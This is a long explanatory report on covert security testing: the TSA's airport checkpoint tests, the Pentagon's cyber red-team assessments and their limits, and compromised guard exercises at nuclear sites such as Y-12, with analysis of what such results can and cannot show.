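GAO has since applied the same approach to veterans' medical centres. Government Executive (2026) reports that in 25 of 26 tests, staff did not notice or respond to an investigator who appeared to be drinking alcohol in a waiting room. Investigators entered non-public areas at eight of 16 facilities. A hospital would learn nothing useful from an average of the two figures, because locking an office door and responding to a drinker in a waiting room are separate problems.

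## What do covert tests of airport checkpoints measure?

Government employees posing as passengers regularly try to carry guns and fake bombs through American airport checkpoints. In the best-known round of these tests, in 2015, screeners reportedly missed the item in 67 of 70 attempts.

A covert checkpoint test measures how often particular testers get particular items past the staff and machines at the checkpoints tested. It doesn't measure a terrorist's chance of success, because a terrorist may choose a different item or route. Even so, the tests have repeatedly exposed weaknesses, and officials have often been slow to fix them.

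### Who tests the checkpoints

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers at about 440 airports and tests its own checkpoints through two offices. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), the Inspection office looks for weaknesses anywhere in the system, including the machines and the procedures, while the Security Operations office tests only whether screeners follow the procedures.

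The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, runs separate tests. Roth (2016), who held that post at the time, told the Senate in *Frustrated Travelers* that his office had carried out eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004. GAO has also run its own tests of airport security, but its 2019 review is more useful here because its staff watched 26 of the TSA's own tests at five airports.

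In a TSA test, managers first notify the agency's director at the airport and the local police. A tester then joins the queue with an item on his body or in a carry-on bag, or checks in a suitcase containing it. Afterwards the testers go over the result with the screeners and their supervisors. By law, a screener who fails may not do that part of the job again until he completes remedial training.

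Each test therefore also trains the screener, who is no longer typical when tested with the same item again, so Inspection discards the results of such repeat tests.

### The 67 failures of 2015

The inspector general's 2015 result became public through a leak. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported for ABC News that testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Their sources were officials briefed on the results. Because the detailed results were secret, Roth could tell the Senate only that they were "troubling and disappointing". The department began making changes well before the audit was final, which fits a very bad result.

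Sixty-seven failures in 70 attempts is a failure rate of 96 percent. On the same generous assumptions, the exact formula used earlier for GAO's tests puts the true rate between about 88 and 99 percent. Seventy attempts are enough to rule out bad luck as the main explanation.

Repeated attempts at the same site probably make the real uncertainty wider, as with GAO's 2024 tests. CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report* says the testers visited 15 airports, while Fishel and colleagues reported dozens. If 15 is right, the testers averaged nearly five attempts per airport.

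The range also applies only to more attempts of the same kind. Suppose checkpoints miss one type of item 98 percent of the time and another type 20 percent of the time. Auditors who carried the first type 68 times and the second type twice would expect about 67 misses in 70 attempts. If they carried each type 35 times, they would expect about 41. The results would differ only because the auditors chose a different mix of items.

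According to Roth, his office designed the 2015 audit to evaluate the software that marks possible threats on a body scanner's display, and how well screeners found and resolved those threats. The result therefore provides much less evidence about the X-ray inspection of checked suitcases, which the office had examined separately. It provides no evidence about attacks that avoid the checkpoint, such as one by an airport worker with access to secure areas.

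Detection also depends on the type of passenger. The TSA searches people it considers high-risk more closely, and its managers told GAO that screeners find more of the test items in these searches. An attacker on a watch list would therefore be more likely to be caught than a tester with an ordinary boarding pass. But Roth warned against relying on this, because most people who carried out terrorist attacks in the United States had been largely unknown to the intelligence agencies.

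A single failure rate can also hide which part of the checkpoint failed. In one of the 2015 attempts, a detector sounded an alarm and screeners stopped the tester but missed the fake bomb during the pat-down, so a better detector would not have changed the result.

The inspector general's office tested checkpoints again in 2017. Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening* reports that the auditors found weaknesses in the equipment and in how screeners did their jobs. ABC News, again citing an unnamed source, put the failure rate at roughly 80 percent.

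The fall from 96 to 80 percent may reflect real improvement, but the auditors may also have carried items that were easier to find. Without the number of attempts, nobody outside the government can calculate an uncertainty range for the second figure. Either way, four out of five attempts still succeeded after two years of reforms.

### "Super terrorists" and untrained auditors

How worrying a failure is depends partly on who carried the item. In 2013 an undercover tester took a fake bomb through Newark airport, and screeners missed it even in a pat-down. John Pistole, who then ran the TSA, told a House hearing that his agency's testers were "super terrorists" who knew its protocols exactly and could hide things in ways that even the best terrorists could not. Two years later, according to Zenko, Roth told Congress that his auditors had no specialised background or training.

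The two men were describing different teams, so both could be right. The ABC story about the 67 failures quoted Pistole's remark without making clear that he was describing a team that did not run those tests, which could lead readers to discount the result.

If Pistole's description is accurate, a tester who gets through shows that someone with expert skills and inside knowledge can beat the checkpoint. Ordinary attackers might still fail, so the result probably overstates the danger from them. But catching such a tester would be very reassuring.

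Roth's description has the opposite effect. A success is more alarming when the attacker is limited, as in Eligible Receiver. Catching an untrained auditor would prove little, because a more skilled attacker might have got through.

But the contrast is less sharp than it appears, because Roth was talking about training and Pistole was talking largely about knowledge. An auditor whose office had been testing checkpoints for more than a decade could know a lot about their weak points without any training as an attacker. The person carrying a test item also needs less skill if an expert has prepared it. At the TSA's Inspection office, specialists in subjects such as explosives and intelligence analysis develop all the test items.

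The TSA's own results also weaken Pistole's argument. Roth told a House subcommittee that the 2015 failures had not surprised the agency, and Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that the agency's internal tests had produced similar results. If auditors with no special training did about as well as the agency's experts, the experts' skill was probably not the reason the screeners failed. However, "similar" is vague, and the two teams may have carried different items.

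### How the TSA designed its own tests

GAO found that the TSA's testing programmes differed greatly in quality. Security Operations used local testing teams at the airports and travelling teams from headquarters, which repeated some of the same tests as a check.

| Programme | Who carries the items | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Undercover testers from headquarters, who may not return to the same airport within a set period | Sound methods in the two reports finished by mid-2018 |
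| Security Operations, travelling teams | About 30 screeners and supervisors from various airports, in six teams | Better secrecy than in local tests, but no written method for comparing the results |
| Security Operations, local teams | People recruited by the TSA's staff at each airport | Checkpoint detection rates too far above those of the travelling teams to meet the TSA's own standard |

Inspection redesigned its tests in 2016. It recruited experts in statistics and engineering and began randomly choosing airports of various sizes in various regions. Its testers learn detailed background stories about their trips, and specialists pack the item the same way for every tester in a given scenario. The office also decides before testing which kinds of results it will discard, so that nobody can drop awkward ones later.

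For one scenario, Inspection ran 280 tests at larger airports. If screeners missed half the items in a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, compared with 12 for 70 tests. Because Inspection chose the airports at random, it could generalize the result to similar airports nationwide. GAO could not have done that with its tests of federal buildings.

Security Operations ran far more tests. GAO analysed 12,000 from the 2017 fiscal year and about 3,600 from the first half of 2018. A single random sample of 12,000 would have a random error of less than one percentage point, but a large sample doesn't correct bias, and the local results were consistently biased. In all three half-year periods that GAO examined, local teams reported higher detection rates at checkpoints than the travelling teams did. The two groups' results for checked baggage were much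 closer.

GAO's comparison included local tests at small airports, which the travelling teams rarely visited, so part of the gap could have come from the mix of airports. But earlier tests also showed a gap. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat the local tests at 40 airports, and Zenko quotes GAO's finding that the screeners did worse when the contractor ran them.

GAO saw two likely causes. The first was that screeners could sometimes tell a test was under way. The second was that about 80 local teams assembled their own test bags, partly from items they bought themselves, which could make a test item easier or harder to find.

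The TSA nevertheless used the local figures as its official measure of performance and sent them every quarter to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending. It therefore gave its overseers false reassurance from thousands of tests, while smaller and more careful tests showed worse results. In October 2018 the TSA told the budget office that it was reviewing the quality of the data and expected to have new measures by the 2020 fiscal year.

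Another problem was that Security Operations did not use the TSA's own risk assessments to choose its test scenarios. The agency's 2016 assessment included 20 scenarios for attacks through the lanes where pre-approved travellers get a lighter check. Only one of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations planned for 2017 involved such a lane. Security Operations managers said they wanted to cover the full range of screening procedures. That is a sensible aim for training, but the resulting overall detection rate does not show how well checkpoints would handle the most likely attacks.

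The tests also explained failures poorly. Testers had to attribute each miss to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or a failure to treat a step as important. GAO staff saw travelling teams pick the same cause for most failures. The testers said they chose it by default after ruling out the other two. The cause matters because a screener who knows the procedure but skips it needs a different remedy from one who doesn't know it.

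### Warnings before September 2001

Complaints that officials ignore bad results are older than the TSA. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulated airport security and had a small red team. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of the team's leaders, told the 9/11 Commission that his team had broken through security up to 90 percent of the time. He said his managers had ordered the team not to write up its reports or retest airports where it had found especially serious weaknesses.

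In March 2003 the US Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, announced that an investigation had supported part of Dzakovic's complaint. The investigation confirmed that the red team had been grossly mismanaged and that this had created a substantial danger to public safety. Gross mismanagement is a lesser charge than the deliberate suppression he had alleged.

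In CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient*, a story from September 2026, a former FAA special agent makes the stronger claim that the attacks should never have happened, because the government knew about the vulnerabilities. The red team's results show that the FAA had good reason to distrust its checkpoints, but they do not show that better screening would have stopped the hijackers, because the rules in 2001 let passengers carry knives with blades shorter than four inches.

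### What the TSA did with its results

At the TSA, slow administration seems to have been a bigger problem than suppression, at least until 2025. In 2014 the inspector general reported that checked-baggage screening had not noticeably improved since 2009, although the TSA had spent $540 million on equipment and $11 million on training. GAO found in 2016 that the TSA did not require airport directors to act on recommendations from covert tests or track whether they did.

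The 2015 leak produced a much stronger response. The TSA drew up 22 major corrective actions and retrained its screeners. In June 2016 Roth said 21 of the 22 actions were still open, but he was satisfied with the effort and thought the agency was assessing its deficiencies honestly for the first time in memory. The poor 2017 results suggest his optimism was partly premature.

The TSA had also created a central process in 2015 for fixing weaknesses that affected the whole system. GAO found that Inspection had submitted nine weaknesses and that, by September 2018, the TSA had not formally resolved any through the process. It had closed one after two years because the responsible office changed a policy. The other eight had been waiting between four months and two and a half years. Three had gone for months without an office in charge of them, and the process had no firm deadlines.

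This record is bad, but slightly less so than the headline suggests. Only three of the nine weaknesses directly involved checkpoint and checked-baggage screening. The TSA had taken temporary measures against some of them, and it accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations for improving its tests and follow-up.

Covert tests led directly to at least one change in screening. In early 2016 an analysis of test failures showed that X-ray operators had trouble judging certain kinds of objects in crowded bags. The TSA tried having passengers put electronics larger than a mobile phone in separate bins. Detection improved in the trial, and the agency extended the procedure nationwide. Zenko argues that ignoring a red team's findings can be far worse than never running the test. Whether or not he is right, the bin procedure shows that the TSA could gain from using data it already had.

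One reason for inaction is that fixes can slow the queue. Zenko attributes the long lines of early 2016 to the reforms and retraining that followed the leak. Roth said the main cause was that the TSA had planned for fewer screeners because it expected to send more passengers through quicker checks, and passenger numbers then rose. But he also said the agency had dropped some of the more dangerous shortcuts after his office's tests, so the two accounts partly overlap. An official who acts on a bad result may therefore be blamed for longer lines, while a weakness he ignores stays hidden unless someone exploits or leaks it.

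### The classified report of 2025

The most recent dispute involves the same trade-off between speed and security. On 8 July 2025 Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, ended the rule requiring most passengers to take off their shoes at checkpoints. WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy* (2026) quotes her department's argument that the change would shorten waiting times, and that newer technology and several layers of security would keep passengers safe. A CBS News source said the department did not directly consult the TSA before announcing the change.

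The inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, then sent covert testers through the checkpoints. On 26 August he sent Noem a seven-day letter, a rarely issued notice for urgent findings. The report remains classified, but press accounts say the auditors found that certain body scanners could not screen shoes effectively. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* notes that the department disputes the claims about the policy.

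If the press accounts are right, a few well-documented tests can establish this finding, because a scanner that cannot examine part of a passenger has the same limit in every test. The 67 failures are evidence of how often people and machines make mistakes, and an error rate takes more tests to estimate. It would still be unclear how many checkpoints use such scanners and whether another check makes up for the gap.

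The department then classified a key finding as top secret and limited access to 13 people, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried* (March 2026). The list included three members of Congress and seven department employees, but none of the TSA's leaders. Cuffari wrote that since 18 September 2025 his office had been unable to discuss the substance of the project with the TSA, the agency that would have to fix the problem.

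A description of the weakness could help an attacker, which justifies keeping the finding from the public but doesn't explain why the TSA's leaders could not see it. Officials can also publish part of such a report safely. In 2019 GAO released a public version of its classified review within three months, leaving out the detection rates and screening procedures but keeping its criticisms of the testing.

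Cuffari issued his final report on 1 November 2025. The department had 90 days, until 30 January 2026, to say whether it agreed and what it would do. Noem later testified that all the recommendations had already been carried out. On 4 March Cuffari wrote to the TSA that he had received no written or oral evidence of this. When CBS News published its story later that month, the report had gone unanswered for nearly five months. Senator Chuck Grassley said that GAO could not obtain the report for its own review.

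The limit on access may not fully explain why the TSA did not respond. According to a letter from Sen. Tammy Duckworth, published by her office in *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, acting TSA head Ha Nguyen McNeill testified under oath that she had read the final version of the report in November 2025 and agreed with its findings and recommendations. This seems to conflict with the CBS account, but she may have read a version without the top-secret finding. Either way, she knew of at least some recommendations months before CBS reported that the agency had not answered them.

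The department told CBS News that it was confident in its layers of security and that the TSA had run over 1,000 red-team tests in the past year. The count measures only how much the agency tested, and the department did not say how many of the tests involved shoes or how many items screeners caught. The TSA's earlier 12,000 tests show that a large count can be misleading.

President Trump announced Noem's dismissal on 5 March 2026, and Markwayne Mullin replaced her later that month. Duckworth wrote to McNeill on 3 April that the TSA had still not sent its required response and that the shoes-on policy remained in force. She demanded that the agency withdraw the policy until it had fixed the problem and the inspector general had tested the fix.

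## How do limits on cyber red teams affect Pentagon weapons and network tests?

The Pentagon pays red teams to attack its own weapons and networks. Its annual reports on these tests describe, often bluntly, how the attacks fall short of what a foreign state could do.

As in Eligible Receiver, most of the limits hold the red team back, so its successes are stronger evidence than its failures. The limits also make it hard to interpret the most encouraging trend in the reports, that red teams are finding it harder to get in.

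### What the test office does

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter from members of the two armed services committees to the defence secretary (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The director reports directly to the secretary and to Congress.

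The office must judge whether operational testing was adequate for each programme on its oversight list, as DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* explains. It also comments on whether testers have the money and facilities they need. The armed services run most of the tests, under plans that the office approves. The office then assesses whether a system does its job, whether troops can keep it working, and whether it survives attack, including attack through its software.

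Since fiscal 2003 the office has also run the Cyber Assessment Program, which Congress ordered. The program examines working networks during major exercises of the combatant commands, the joint headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a field such as transport. The office pays for the red teams, but most of the attackers belong to the military services.

### From a joint search to an attack

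The Department of Defense (2020) divides cyber testing into developmental testing, under its research and engineering staff, and operational testing, under the test office. Operational testing normally has two steps. First, in a cooperative assessment, testers work openly with the people who run the system to look for weaknesses. Then, in an adversarial assessment, a red team attacks while the system's usual users try to carry out their mission.

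A cyber test can fail at the cooperative stage, before a red team simulates an attack. In February 2025 the Air Force held a cooperative assessment at one of its air operations centres, the headquarters that plan and direct air campaigns. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the test was good enough to find weaknesses in the centre's older software, but the testers could not collect usable data on the newer software, Block 20, at the same site. DOT&E blames operational constraints, decisions by system administrators and poor support from the programme's managers. The same thing had happened in fiscal 2024, when the site also held an adversarial assessment.

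### What the red teams lack

In fiscal 2021, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) compared its red teams with what intelligence agencies knew about advanced attackers. According to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*, the most common gaps were too little time on the network, limited tools, weak techniques, unrealistic rules of engagement, and failure to plan a coherent campaign from start to finish.

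Red teams also have little time, usually one or two weeks in an ordinary exercise or test. The SolarWinds intruders, whose case the office discusses in the same report, used new methods to get into commercial networks, erased the signs of their presence and kept their access for months.

A short test may miss a weakness that an attacker with more time would find. Suppose an attacker has the same 5 percent chance of getting in each week, regardless of earlier attempts. The chance of getting in is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 percent, over a two-week test and 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74 percent, over 26 weeks. About nine in ten two-week tests would therefore end without a breach, although an attacker with half a year would probably get in. Real defenders get more chances to notice an intruder who keeps trying, so the true gap may be smaller.

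Even a red team that gets in may not be allowed to do much. In 2021 the office wrote that the people in charge of exercises "seldom permit" realistic cyber effects because these could spoil other training. Organizers refloated the fleet in Millennium Challenge for a similar reason. The office said that limiting cyber effects gave troops and leaders a "false sense of confidence". By fiscal 2025 commanders were allowing "controlled, low-impact effects" but were still cautious about anything riskier.

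Someone then has to estimate what a full attack would have done. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2023 reports that leaders of the cyber opposing force helped exercise controllers work out how intrusions would affect the mission that year. The controllers wrote those effects into the scenario, so the damage from real intrusions was a matter of judgement, much like the umpires' rulings in 1932. DOT&E has also designed wargames to show leaders the kind of damage that exercises on working networks don't allow.

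Red teams cannot test some systems at all. The Pentagon keeps classified data in commercial clouds, and in 2021 its contracts did not allow it to test the parts of the cloud that the vendors own. Two years later, its main cloud contracts and a recent law required such tests, but limited access had still prevented them. These clouds are an obvious target, so a test that finds no weaknesses in the rest of a network still misses a route that a state attacker might well prefer.

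Nuclear command networks lack the capacity to support operations and testing at the same time, and the Pentagon is also modernising them. In 2023 the office was paying for a virtual copy of some of the older systems so that red teams could attack the copy instead. This is a sensible way around the limit, provided somebody checks that the copy behaves like the original.

The red teams are also short of skilled operators. In 2021 DOT&E called them "stretched thin". In 2023 it reported that they had lost many of their mid-level and most skilled operators over several years, could not match private-sector salaries, and would need many years to replace the people they had lost. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E still asks for more red-team members and more expertise in cloud systems, radio links and artificial intelligence.

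Secrecy also weakens the attacks, because intelligence about the most capable adversaries is often classified too highly for testers to fully copy their methods. Virus scanners can also recognise red-team software. If that stops an exercise, the defenders learn little about how they would fare against a state that writes its own tools. In fiscal 2023 a working group was developing a way to change the software's recognisable traces so that scanners would miss it.

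### Are the defences better, or the attackers weaker?

According to the office's report for fiscal 2014, nearly every weapon programme tested that year had significant vulnerabilities, many as basic as outdated or badly configured software.

MeriTalk, a trade news site, reported that in fiscal 2018 the office drew on 50 cyber tests with the commands and services and nearly 70 other cybersecurity events, and that some red teams were having more trouble getting in. But the office did not think defenses were improving faster than foreign attackers, and it wrote that "there remains a gap" between its red teams and the most advanced threats. ExecutiveGov, another trade site, also reported this gap.

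The pandemic reduced the programme to 33 assessments in fiscal 2020, when DOT&E still considered important missions at high risk of disruption. The number rose to 45 in fiscal 2021 and 49 in fiscal 2022. That year DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* again reported that shortages of people and resources limited tests against state-level attackers.

The fiscal 2023 report has the most informative results. Network perimeter defences were effective at most of the commands and services assessed, and defenders stopped the red team before it reached its goal in more events than before. But once inside, the red teams generally succeeded. The office added that a persistent adversary would very probably get through any perimeter, given enough time.

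In fiscal 2025 the red teams found it harder to gain and keep access. The office reported this in the same sentence as a request for more resources for the teams, and did not say how much of the difficulty came from better defences.

Both explanations are probably partly true. The best evidence for better defences comes from comparisons within a single year, because a general decline in the red teams cannot explain why they do worse against some defenders than others. In 2023, local defence teams with more resources and training tended to be more capable. The office had earlier reported that red teams struggled to damage missions where well-trained people actively defended a network built on "Zero Trust" ideas, which call for checking users and devices even after they are inside.

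The comparison over time is weaker because the red teams lost experienced people in the same years that the defences seemed to improve. Commands also receive recommendations after each assessment, and the office says they almost always do better the next time. That improvement is progress against weaknesses a red team has already found, but it is weaker evidence of progress against those the team missed.

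A stronger perimeter can make a short test less informative, because a team that spends its two weeks trying to get in never finds out how poorly the interior is defended. Testers can avoid this by starting some attacks from inside, as European rules for banks allow with "leg-ups", as long as they report those results separately from the results of attacks that began outside.

The number of events is also a poor guide. The office counted more than 70 in fiscal 2025, up from 45 in fiscal 2021, but most of the added events were not exercises in which red teams try to disrupt a mission. The categories in the two reports match only roughly.

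| Type of assessment | Fiscal 2021 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on missions during exercises | 12 | 16 |
| Cooperative network tests, tabletop games and similar events | 13 | 12 |
| Physical security | 2 | 9 |
| America's own offensive cyber and related operations | 4 | 12 |
| Special projects and technologies | 8 | 17 |
| Persistent cyber operations | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 45 | 72 |

Only four of the 27 additional events were exercises of the first type. Some of the others, such as tests of America's own cyber weapons, are not evidence about defence.

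### Attacks that last for months

The office mainly addresses the shortage of time through what it calls persistent cyber operations, in which a red team stays on selected networks for months so it can explore slowly, raise its level of access and wait. In fiscal 2020 an Army team ran such operations remotely for six commands, and the pandemic did not interrupt them.

In fiscal 2021 there were so few planners and operators that the office itself called the effort more "part-time" than persistent. The work came closer to persistent in fiscal 2023, when three red teams operated for about six months in several regions against targets chosen from real intelligence. They were supporting two large exercises, Pacific Sentry and Turbo Challenge.

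The teams in the long operation also handed their access to the exercise's red team, which could then start inside the network and attack when it chose. A state planning for war would also try to get inside before the fighting began, though a programme manager might call this head start unfair. It is realistic when the red team gained the access by its own efforts and the defenders had a fair chance to find it.

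It is harder to tell what these operations found that short tests missed. In 2021 the office wrote that the operations "may identify" subtler and more widespread weaknesses, and in 2023 that they "help identify" them. The firmer wording suggests that the office had seen examples by then, but neither report describes one, and the detailed results for each command are classified.

The fiscal 2025 report describes how red teams used access gained at commands around the world to prepare for and attack targets in other regions. A short test confined to one headquarters would probably miss that route, because each headquarters might look well defended when examined alone. The office also warned that year that links between networks magnify the risk from a local weakness.

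The method has spread slowly. The office wanted every combatant command to be eligible each year, but the six campaigns of fiscal 2025 covered only five of the eleven commands, plus the Air Force. Congress separately asked about persistent operations on missile defence networks. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024 lists that task as complete but gives no results.

### The officials who called the tests unrealistic

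Weapon systems have a similar record. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, published in October 2018, reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017. Testers, often using fairly simple tools, had routinely found weaknesses that could stop a weapon from doing its job. In one case, a team of two got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Programme officials told GAO they believed their systems were secure, and they dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

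They could have been right about particular tests. If testers receive a password or a design document that no outsider could get, their success may be a false alarm. But the objection holds only if the testers had a specific advantage that a foreign intelligence service could not obtain by theft or bribery. Most of the general limits on the tests make them more likely to miss weaknesses than to exaggerate them. GAO thought that the known weaknesses were probably only a fraction of the total, because the Pentagon had not tested every programme and the tests did not cover the full range of threats.

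Later tests give little support to the officials' confidence. In fiscal 2025 the test office sent teams on nine missions to try to get into buildings, as an attacker might first have to do, and they found weaknesses at several secure facilities that exposed the networks inside. Keeping a weapon off the internet does not make it safe either, because ships, aircraft and vehicles depend on radio signals. In fiscal 2023 fairly simple attacks through such signals caused critical disruption to missions.

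Some bad results persisted when testers returned. The Air Force's Defense Enterprise Accounting and Management System failed its cyber test in fiscal 2015. By the next major test, in fiscal 2017 and 2018, it had improved enough to do its job, but it still could not survive a cyber attack. An accounting system's results can't establish how missiles would perform, but they show that a developer can fix a system's ordinary faults and still leave it vulnerable to cyber attack.

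The officials may have been right about some of the results they rejected. GAO did not publish enough about the individual weapons for outsiders to check. If a programme manager says an attack was unrealistic, testers could fairly ask which step was unrealistic, remove it and run the test again.

The Pentagon has tried to involve testers sooner. Under a new policy described in DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report*, planning for operational tests starts when the programme does. Before a system is built, weaknesses are cheaper to fix and managers have less reason to resist a result.

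### When there is too little data to judge

A programme can also avoid a bad cyber result by never having a proper test. The office distinguishes this from a good result in its reports, but a reader who looks only for failures could easily miss the difference.

| System | What testers did | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force accounting system | Ran cyber tests in fiscal 2015 and again in 2017–18 | It was insecure both times |
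| Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint, security software for Navy computers | Assessed it in fiscal 2021, with positive results | It did well against the attacks they tried |
| Air Force deployment-planning system | Collected only surveys in 2024 | Its security is unknown |
| Block 20 software for air operations centres | Could not collect usable cyber data | Its security is unknown |
| Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a set of systems for US Cyber Command | Collected too little data, as DOT&E reported | Its resilience is unknown |

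The second row of the table comes closest to showing a secure system. The Navy's plan for its office software included the product, and the assessment helped the Pentagon decide to use it on all Navy endpoints (computers and similar devices), which was a reasonable use of the evidence. But that same year, 2021, the office said its red teams could not routinely imitate sophisticated attackers, so the result does not show that the software would stop one.

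The most troubling case is DCAPES, the deployment-planning system that helps the Air Force decide which people and equipment to send to a war. Its testers departed from the plan that DOT&E had approved and did not survey a representative sample of users. DOT&E therefore could not say whether the system worked or whether it could withstand an attack. The Air Force still approved full deployment in December 2024.

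In July 2025 the office took DCAPES off its oversight list, saying that development was stable and no major upgrades were planned. It dropped the accounting system that same month because all the testing needed for formal purchasing decisions was complete. Neither decision was based on a finding that the system was secure. The office's history of the accounting system includes no later test that reversed the bad cyber result, and the office advised the Air Force to keep testing the system.

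Block 20 shows how the gap can persist. The Air Force still releases the software in small steps but did no operational testing of it in fiscal 2025. The office has recommended a cyber test of the system's software supply chain in every annual report since fiscal 2022.

### The cuts of 2025

In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the test office to cut its civilian staff and end any functions that the law did not require or that duplicated other work. GAO audited the effects from January to June 2026 and found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

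According to GAO slides cited by the Office of Senator Warren, the number of authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173. That is about two programmes per civilian post before the cuts and nearly six afterwards, not counting military staff and contractors. GAO refers to several factors behind the decision to shorten the list, so the staff cuts alone don't explain it.

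Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that the reductions "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". According to the letter, staff lost access for about two months to test data that a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed for them, and they had less access to secure rooms. These rooms matter for cyber work because so many of the results are classified.

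Oversight of newer weapons was also limited. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more programmes that use a faster route to the field. By February 2026, its list included only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of these programmes and of classified ones.

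The effect on cyber testing is less clear. The services supply most of the red teams, so cutting the office's own staff does not directly reduce the number of red-teamers, and the office still counted more than 70 cyber assessments in the fiscal year of the cuts. The cuts are more likely to leave fewer people to compare a test with its plan and point out that the data are inadequate, as the office did with DCAPES. The cuts did not cause that failure, which happened in 2024. The office says it plans to study how recent reductions have affected expertise across the Pentagon's testing workforce.

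In his memorandum, Hegseth promised savings of more than $300 million a year. The lawmakers wrote that by May 2026 the department had given no analysis to justify the reorganisation and asked for one by 26 August. They also complained that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, and asked Hegseth to restore them.

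## What happens when defenders expect the test or know the testers?

Operators of US nuclear power plants learn the date of an official mock attack about ten weeks in advance. They can use the warning to put extra guards on duty, and if the attack plan leaks, the guards can rehearse their response. The guards may also know the attackers' habits, or the attackers may work for a company that would lose money if they beat the guards.

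When defenders expect a test or know the testers, the results usually give false reassurance. An announced exercise can show whether guards would win a fight they were ready for, but it is poor evidence that they would notice an unexpected one. At Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, guards won every battle in a compromised test in 2003. Nine years later, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences and reached the wall of the plant's uranium store.

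### Extra guards on the day

Since 1982 the NRC has tested nuclear power plants with force-on-force exercises, in which mock attackers try to damage the equipment that protects the reactor or the spent fuel. In 2003 GAO found that plants used more guards during these exercises than on a normal day. The attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and their rubber guns could not imitate gunfire. The extra guards and the untrained attackers both helped the defence. The guns could have helped either side, because somebody had to decide who had shot whom.

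An exercise held with extra guards on duty measures the strongest defence a plant can mount when it knows the date. This is somewhat useful, because intelligence agencies might warn a plant of a real attack. But attackers who can choose when to strike will face an ordinary shift.

Guards at the Department of Energy's (DOE) Y-12 site described the same practice, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). They said managers had kept armed colleagues on stand-by for exercises, which could add six or seven defenders who would not normally have been available. On a hypothetical shift of 30, seven more people would enlarge the force by almost a quarter. Managers had also allegedly replaced poorly prepared guards with better ones.

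An official of Wackenhut Services, the guard contractor, acknowledged the past use of stand-by staff. The inspectors heard that the company had changed its procedures after learning of the problem in late 2000 or 2001. One new procedure was to record where the guards were at a given moment and start the exercise from those positions. This should keep extra people out, but a manager who knows the date can still choose who works that shift.

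### A perfect score at Y-12

Live tests at Y-12 cost between $50,000 and $85,000 each, so the site ran most of its scenarios as computer simulations and used real people to check a selection. On 26 June 2003 the guards won all four scenarios of a live test, although the simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. The federal site manager became suspicious, began an inquiry and asked the inspector general for help.

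The inspectors found that two of the defending guards had watched the four computer simulations the day before the test. Both denied that this had affected what they did or what they told others. But the inspectors watched the simulations themselves and saw that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. They also heard that the order of the remaining targets had spread among the lower ranks after the first battle. The inspector general concluded that the results were tainted and that nobody should rely on them.

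The defenders might have won all four battles even without the leak, because computer models can be too pessimistic. The site held live tests partly to check for that. But once the two guards had seen the scenarios, the site could no longer tell whether the defenders won because the model was wrong or because they knew what to expect.

When a scenario leaks, the exercise tests whether guards can carry out a prepared response. In a real attack, they would first have to work out which alarm mattered and which movement was a feint, but after a leak they may already know.

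The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, and several said that leaks went back to the mid-1980s. Managers had allegedly told guards which building and wall the attackers would strike, and whether they would stage a diversion. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, guards reportedly had about three weeks to plan against a known number of attackers. Some had parked trucks to serve as cover. Others had removed the batteries from their laser equipment, or smeared mud or Vaseline over the sensors, so that it would not register simulated gunshots that hit them.

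The guards had named two Wackenhut employees, who denied passing on any secret details. They said that the company trained its guards at the most vulnerable places, where the tests also concentrated, so a guard might wrongly infer that somebody had leaked the plan. This could explain why guards had practised at the right building, but it is a much weaker explanation for how they knew the exact number of attackers. One of the two also said that guards had tampered with the laser equipment years earlier, and that managers had acted when they caught someone.

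The inspector general found the guards' accounts credible and compelling, but he had no documents to support or refute the older allegations. The evidence for the 2003 leak is much stronger, because the dispute was only about the leak's effect.

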